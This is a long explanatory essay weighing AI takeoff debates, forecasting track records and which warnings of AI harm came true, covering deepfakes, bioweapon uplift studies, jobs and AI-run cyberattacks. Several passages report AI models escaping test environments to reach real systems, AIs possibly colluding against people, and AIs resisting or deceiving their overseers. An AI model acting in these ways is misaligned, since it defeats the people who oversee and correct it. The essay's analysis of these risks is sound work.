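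Public rankings can therefore miss a growing lead, or a rival that has caught up. They would be least informative at the start of a takeoff if the leading companies went quiet, as Kokotajlo expected. The rankings of late 2026 are still evidence for Sacks's view, because a delay like the six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview is too short to hide a very long lead. But they cannot rule out that one company has recently begun to pull away.

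Several companies are now trying to start the process that Bostrom described. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that investors were increasingly betting on self-improving AI. Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on recursive self-improvement. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and another, Discovery Loop, planned to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI. With so many companies competing, a takeoff could well begin with several of them close together. The example above shows how the gaps between them could then widen even if none of them slowed down.

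### Would rival AIs keep one another in check?

Sacks had a basis for attributing the idea of a single runaway AI to the "doomers". Bostrom gave it a central place in an influential book, and Hanson thought much of the book rested on it. By 2019 the people around Kokotajlo were calling it "the original Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm" and dismissing it as unrealistic. Much of the shift to multiple AIs came years before Sacks's post, and Bostrom had included a chapter on worlds with several superintelligences from the start, so the shift was not simply a response to the clustering of 2025. Sacks could still fairly complain that a theory is hard to refute if its supporters make such a shift when the evidence changes.

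Sacks is also right that rivals of similar strength make it less likely that one AI will rule everyone. Bostrom wrote that if a single system takes control, its values will almost entirely determine what happens next. Several systems would limit one another. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed in 2007 that many AIs and people could live under a shared constitution. A participant in Grace's reading group quoted him and explained that AIs could monitor other AIs that were too fast for people to follow.

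This more developed version of Sacks's balance of power has the same weakness, because it depends on AIs staying on people's side. Competing companies train their systems in similar ways, so the same fault could appear in all of them. Axios reported that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had reached real systems during tests. These incidents were far from a takeover, but they show that rivals' models can fail in the same way. AIs with goals of their own might also gain more from cooperating with each other than from protecting people. The American and Chinese systems cooperate with each other in one ending of *AI 2027*.

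Bostrom also warned that even if no AI seized power, competition from cheaply copied digital workers could push wages below what a person needs to live on. He compared people to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s as cars and tractors replaced them. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote for governments that share out the gains, but these advantages would last only as long as people could enforce their property rights and laws against the machines.

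## How accurate were the forecasts of AI progress?

Few of the people who warned about a takeoff said when it would happen, but both worried and unworried forecasters have predicted what AI would be able to do by particular dates, many of which have passed. In 2021 and 2022, almost everyone who made numerical forecasts of AI progress, including the most worried, expected it to be slower than it was. By 2025 the forecasts had largely caught up with actual progress, and some of the boldest predicted advances sooner than they came.

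### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. It asked 169 people to estimate the chances of various threats to humanity, and of nearer-term events that might be relevant to those threats. Some participants were experts in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether the best short-term forecasters had a particular view of the long-term risks.

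The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that have answers so far. The table shows the chance each group gave to the results AI achieved.

| Milestone | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
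| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these four results a chance of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. An event with a 10% chance is not very surprising by itself, and the four results are closely related because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. Still, both groups expected slower progress on every one.

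The experts did better here and were also more worried. In the tournament's original results, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy and their view of the long-term risks.

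The experts' better record on AI may not mean much, because experts did worse than superforecasters at predicting the price of a climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts expected more change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Individuals in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple formula that extended existing trends.

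### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful, also made forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. They had struggled to find other disagreements that would be settled soon. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

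In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky won because he had given this result twice the probability that Christiano did, which earned him one "bit" of credit under their scoring rule. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Yudkowsky, the more pessimistic of the two, was therefore the better forecaster on this question, though he too thought gold was unlikely.

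Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

The medal was partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder. Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and in 2025 both models failed to solve it.

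### Forecasts one year ahead

In a survey at the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Three quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to something "extremely bad", such as extinction. Half expected that kind of AI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

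| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 81% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 41% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 73% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

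The forecasts were accurate, at least for test scores. The main mistakes were underestimating revenue by almost half and expecting the public to worry much sooner than it did. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of results did little to show which group was right about the timing.

Some people who worry about AI expected faster progress than occurred. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. He has since admitted he was wrong about the timing. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but six months later this was true of a few AI companies at most. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that by August 2025 AI would be able to complete software tasks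 that take a person eight hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay did much to promote the race to superintelligence, has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the other four as open or too early to judge. The deadline for his prediction of AGI by 2027 has not yet passed. He was clearly wrong to expect open-weight models to fade. Chinese companies have since released several of the strongest open-weight models, which matters for his argument that the United States could keep a decisive lead.

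### Did progress stall with GPT-5?

GPT-5 disappointed people who had expected a large advance, and some of them concluded in August 2025 that AI progress was levelling off. Krishnan, then at the White House, saw the model as evidence that AGI was not imminent. Testing whether progress was levelling off requires a measure without a maximum score.

The best-known such measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each would take a skilled person, usually by timing people who do it. They run a model on the tasks and plot its success rate against those times. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is the time a person would need, and a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

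The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and about five hours by the start of 2026. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. Greenblatt had put the doubling time at about seven months over the long run and four and a half months in early 2025.

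AI kept improving at a steady exponential rate. The people who said in August 2025 that progress had plateaued were wrong, though they were right that GPT-5 was not a leap, which was a real setback for anyone who had predicted one.

The numbers are less certain than the trend. METR had few long tasks for testing the best models. Even after it expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

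In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew that guess as much too low and said she now expected more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first guess. The comparison is not conclusive because the new tasks are harder than the ones she had in mind, but her revised forecast may well have been further off than the original.

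Time horizons also miss a lot. You would not trust a model that fails half the time to do important work unsupervised. Most of the tasks have clear instructions and automatic checks, and AI companies can train models on that kind of problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the designs useful, and that the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. It is also unclear what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt whether any finite horizon would be enough.

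### How the authors of "AI 2027" graded themselves

The scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025 contains many numbers and dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared it with what had happened by the end of that year. For each quantity, they calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They then averaged these paces by category.

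The forecasters estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Giving every prediction equal weight yields 75%, but they preferred the lower figure because seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered a less direct sign of ability. In July 2026 they raised their estimate to about 75% after more results came in.

AI 2027's worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best model scored 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also conceded a point that helps Sacks when it estimated that the leading American company's real lead at the start of 2026 was two months or less, instead of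 the three to nine months in the scenario.

It is too early to fully grade the forecasts for 2026, but the results so far are mixed. The leading company was forecast to earn $55 billion a year, and by August Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. The central forecast was also that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with an 80% success rate. The best public models METR has tested are still far short of that, managing 27-hour tasks at the easier standard of 50%.

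### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The most important prediction in *AI 2027* is about how much AI speeds up its own development. METR investigated this inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on models, computing power and staff. It also compared the rise in Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests since October 2025 with the rise over the previous year and a half.

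Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Together, these figures imply that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. The index covers well-specified tasks, so, like time horizons, it doesn't measure performance on less well-specified ones. Outsiders also cannot check METR's reasoning and have to rely on its judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation,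 which is plausible, that the material "could accelerate other AI developers".

Even so, the report had a large effect on forecasts. In *AI 2027*, AI nearly doubles the speed of research on algorithms by the end of 2026. Overall progress would be only about one and a half times as fast, because compute does not speed up in the same way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

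They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their dates have moved back and forth. They moved later during 2025, and by February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to the middle of 2028. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable, and they have published their reasons each time. But if one heavily redacted report can move a forecast this far, it is unwise to plan on a particular year. Their simpler calculations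 in November, most of which assume that recent trends will continue, gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But the diminishing returns and hardware shortages that Arbel and Tokson expect could stop the compounding.

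### Must people still prompt the models and check their work?

Sacks's observation in August 2025 that people had to prompt models heavily and verify what they produced was accurate at the time, but agents can now do more without help. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October without help, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

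These are real jobs, not test questions, so they are a better guide to usefulness than METR's tasks. But staff choose what to hand over and probably avoid some jobs they expect to go badly, and an agent may fail because nobody told it something a colleague would know. The figures also come from the company that sells the agents.

Sacks remains partly right, because an agent that fails at more than half of such tasks still needs someone to check its work. The figures put the 50% horizon for OpenAI's everyday research at two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap discredits the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. An extrapolation of METR's trend gave almost 27 hours for September. He calculates that this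 is 133 times what OpenAI's agents manage at work, which implies about 12 minutes for those agents.

Naam's multiple exaggerates the gap between METR's tests and real work, because the extrapolation was well above what METR later measured. METR's November figure was 27 hours at 50% success. But the comparison with OpenAI's data is a serious reason to doubt that time horizons can be taken literally.

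The size of the forecasting error depends on whether AI's gap on messy work is growing. If AI is ten times worse at messy work but improves at it just as fast, then at METR's doubling time the forecasts are wrong by only about a year. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that pace continues, the error will grow every month. Four months of data from one company are not enough to be sure. Naam also lists the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead, and he wants Anthropic to publish the kind of data OpenAI has published.

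Heavy prompting has most clearly become unnecessary in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In 2022, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would be good enough by 2025 to win a medal in a mathematics competition for school students.

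These proofs show that AI can now do some of the hardest intellectual work, provided that someone can state the problem exactly and check the answer. They are weaker evidence that AI is reliable. The model made progress on about one problem in eleven, which is impressive for open problems but would be too low a success rate for accounting. The proofs also still need to be checked. According to the Xena Project (2026), about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it posted them because of a sign error.

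### Fast progress and danger

Fast progress in AI doesn't by itself show that AI is dangerous. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the article that gives their new dates, but the dates alone don't justify one. They also claim that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could accept every date and look forward to AI's medical discoveries. Speed matters to the warnings mainly because it determines how much time there is to find out who is right.

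If AI progress had really stalled in August 2025, Sacks would have had a good argument that there was no hurry, whatever one thought about the long run.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished AI's abilities from its impact in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that it would transform the economy over decades because, after a method is invented, companies have to build useful products and people and institutions have to change how they work. They thought that this slow spread would give society time to keep AI under control, and that high test scores were a poor guide to AI's impact.

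The gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's daily work supports them on the last point. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed METR's move towards testing models on such tasks. Revenue growth is harder to reconcile with slow adoption. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was almost five times as high at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, more than even the worried forecasters had expected. Much of that money comes from programmers, who adopt new software sooner than hospitals or courts do.

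Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for the whole economy covers decades, so nobody can grade it yet. But their reassurance that people can keep control of AI depends on the idea that AI can't change much until the outside world adopts it. An AI company that automates its own research can skip most of that adoption process because it is the developer, the customer and the employer.

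## Which warnings of harm have come true, and which have not?

Warnings of harm are harder to grade than forecasts of test scores. Many warnings included no date, some applied only if companies took no precautions, and people often remember them as more definite than they were. Sceptics point to four apparent false alarms: OpenAI's refusal to publish a language model in 2019, fears that AI fakes would corrupt the 2024 elections, predictions of disaster from open-weight models, and Amodei's 2023 testimony about biological weapons. The warnings about cyberattacks and disobedient AI systems have been much more accurate.

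### The model OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects, but published only a much smaller version. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse and fakes, and send spam. It called its decision to withhold the full model "an experiment" and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". This was more tentative than calling GPT-2 too dangerous to release, which is how people often retell it. Three of the announcement's seven authors, including Amodei and Clark, later helped to found Anthropic.

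OpenAI then published larger versions in stages while outside researchers looked for problems. In a survey by a team at Cornell, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest model. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But when OpenAI published the full model that November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

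The sceptics are right about GPT-2 itself. The full model did no visible harm once anyone could use it, so the nine-month delay in releasing it probably prevented little. But OpenAI thought the process had helped it anticipate misuse and was worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review.

In August 2019, OpenAI also predicted that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time", and they have. Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) describes an operation that OpenAI reported stopping in October 2026. Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. OpenAI had named misleading news and impersonation as dangers in 2019. The damage so far is modest, though, and falls far short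 of leaving the public unable to trust anything it reads.

### Deepfakes and elections

In January 2024, at the start of a year of elections around the world, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and said AI was amplifying it. Kapoor and Narayanan quote this warning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video. Six weeks before the US election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information, according to Brookings.

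In early 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice, which seemed to confirm warnings about AI in elections. PolitiFact reports that a street magician from New Orleans made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and that the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The case stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, spread with little help from AI.

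Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide that the magazine *Wired* had collected. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes their main findings in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*. Half of the uses were not deceptive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that misinformation depends more on demand than on supply, which would mean that cheaper fakes have little effect.

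But their sample contains only cases that somebody noticed. Brookings accepted that the worst predictions had failed but argued that researchers had too little data to call the whole thing a false alarm.

The 2026 midterms were a better test because campaigns used far more AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. But Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements had not swayed voters. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents most often faked with AI, won his Senate race in Texas.

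One candidate's win is weak evidence that the fakes had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. But the result fits earlier research on political advertising. In 2017 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Voters' general resistance to persuasion seems to be the main reason AI fakes did not sway them.

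That is fortunate, because the technical defences are weak. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

Deepfakes became common about two years later than predicted, and the prediction that they would decide elections has not come true. Neither outcome is much evidence for or against the doomers, because the alarm over deepfakes came largely from international bodies, intelligence officials and the press.

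### Open-weight models

The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, after the company had given them to selected researchers. That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that people could misuse the model for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Amodei was more guarded in his July testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), where he said that bad actors could repurpose open models "if powerful enough open-source models become available".

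When LLaMA appeared, Kapoor and Narayanan correctly predicted that it would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. People who expected disaster from the models of 2023 were wrong. By December 2026, developers had released hundreds of open-weight models, some of them close to the best closed models at everyday work, and nobody had publicly traced a catastrophe to any of them.

Some lesser harms have occurred. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones, CyberScoop reported in November 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences, with Taiwan as the default target. Anthropic banned the linked accounts, but the researcher was also running a model on an internal network,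 where no AI company could switch it off.

Sacks and other supporters of open models can point to more than three years of wide benefits without a disaster. But for most of that time, the models could not have caused one. The serious version of the warning was always about powerful models, so its first real test is only beginning now. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind on such abilities, the first ones as good at hacking as Mythos Preview should arrive around the end of 2026.

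### Biological weapons

Critics of Anthropic probably quote the prediction in Amodei's Senate testimony more than any other. He told the senators that AI systems could already supply some of the specialised knowledge needed for a biological attack, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that they would "fill in all the missing pieces", but only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

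Amodei warned that, under certain conditions, AI might become able to help with a biological attack. He did not predict that one would happen. The period he named ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and nobody has publicly linked a biological attack to AI during it or since. Critics can fairly object that a forecast with so many qualifications is almost impossible to prove wrong. He also opened the same testimony with a blunter warning of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security" over those years.

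It is easier to investigate whether AI gained the ability. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But answering questions is different from working in a laboratory, where much depends on manual skill and judgement gained through practice.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the difference with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, at the start of Amodei's period, the participants attempted tasks resembling those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

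Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups said YouTube helped them most.

The AI seemed to help a little. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Either way, two years after the testimony, AI was not filling in all the missing pieces for beginners.

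The later evidence is more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute's studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations from the summer trial and found that the models had often given participants wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. They expect a new trial with better models could find a larger effect, but no one has run one yet.

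Officials are still concerned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, raised the subject in his annual threat update in October. However, it also notes that the models the UK institute tested still struggled to complete one important kind of genetic design from start to finish.

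Companies have also at least partly met Amodei's condition. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution, because the model's test results had improved. The absence of an attack is therefore what one would expect whether the danger was never real or it was real and the guardrails worked.

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked five sets of researchers whose work could have helped to develop biological weapons. One set wanted help with a grant proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, and Anthropic believed the work would take place at a military institute. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings, called them "chilling examples" of state weapons developers using AI. But Anthropic did not accuse the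 researchers of intending harm, because similar work can lead to vaccines, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

The disclosures are good evidence that people with worrying projects want AI's help and try to hide their purpose, but they do not show that AI made a weapon possible. They also show a limit to what one careful company can achieve, because the researchers behind the grant proposal had arranged for another AI model to receive any request Claude refused.

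Anthropic also described a kind of misuse that Amodei had not mentioned in 2023. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to help write rocket guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group has a working weapon.

### Office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs by 2030, a deadline that has not yet passed. Sacks rejected the forecast within weeks. He blamed a "doomer cult" for predictions of mass job loss and did not expect "a giant wave of unemployment", according to Quartz's *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to a giant*. He thought AI might instead raise economic growth to 4 or 5%. Two months later he wrote that people would lose their jobs to "someone who uses AI better" rather than to AI itself, as Lichtenberg reported.

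The research published in 2026 gives each of them some support.

| Country | Who studied it | Evidence of an effect | Evidence against a large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August) | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers | No widespread displacement |
| United States | Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US (November) | 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict | AI is only a possible cause |
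| France | Banque de France (October) | Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations | No discernible fall in total headcount |
| Canada | Statistics Canada (November) | Youth hiring fell | It also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI |

The American and French studies suggest that companies are hiring fewer beginners and keeping the staff they have. Axios reported that the Burning Glass researchers traced the missing white-collar jobs to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs. Amodei was worried about beginners, but the effect is much smaller than he forecast. Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, and that gap applied to every entry-level office job, the loss would be well short of half of those jobs.

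AI may not have caused all of the decline. In the Burning Glass figures, white-collar employment starts falling in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT appeared and before many companies could have reorganised around it. Interest rates had risen sharply by then, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. The Canadian finding that hiring also fell for jobs AI does not affect suggests other causes too.

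Sacks has been right so far that there would be no wave of unemployment. His remark about losing a job to someone who uses AI better is less reassuring for graduates, because it doesn't cover people who never get a first job. Amodei's forecast is unproven and has more than three years left to run.

### Cyberattacks

In his 2023 testimony, Amodei listed cybersecurity among the fields in which people might misuse AI "on a grand scale". Anthropic gave a much more specific warning in April 2026, when it said that its new Mythos Preview model was too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software first.

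The announcement was also good advertising, and some people suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. Anthropic's warning was therefore broadly accurate, though better supported on exploiting flaws than on finding them.

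The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI can take them over without human help. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on that network. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

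The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. But the institute had not deliberately left a way in, and $168 is so little that an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

There is also much more evidence from real attacks than a year earlier. Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another case, criminals gained access to airline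 systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not evidence of how common such attacks are. None of the attackers used Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models, possibly because the restrictions on those models worked. They carried out these attacks with weaker models that were already on sale.

Cyberattacks appear to have risen sharply in the autumn. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Nippon.com, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is more than seven times the spring daily rate, although a single attack on a shared supplier can produce many reports, and some may not have involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that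 AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

The optimists' best evidence is the British agency's assessment. The agency judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws. No AI-assisted attack is yet publicly known to have disabled a power grid or a banking system for long.

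Even so, officials no longer act as if this warning were a hoax. In June, the administration took two Anthropic models off the market because of their cyber abilities. In September, while accusing Amodei of self-interest, Sacks told AI companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled "a truly damaging cyberattack", as Garekar reported. That argument makes sense only if such an attack is a realistic possibility.

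### AI systems that act against instructions

Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned long before ChatGPT that an AI might pursue its goal in ways its designers never intended, and might resist or deceive people who got in its way. Until 2026, most of the evidence of such behavior came from laboratories.

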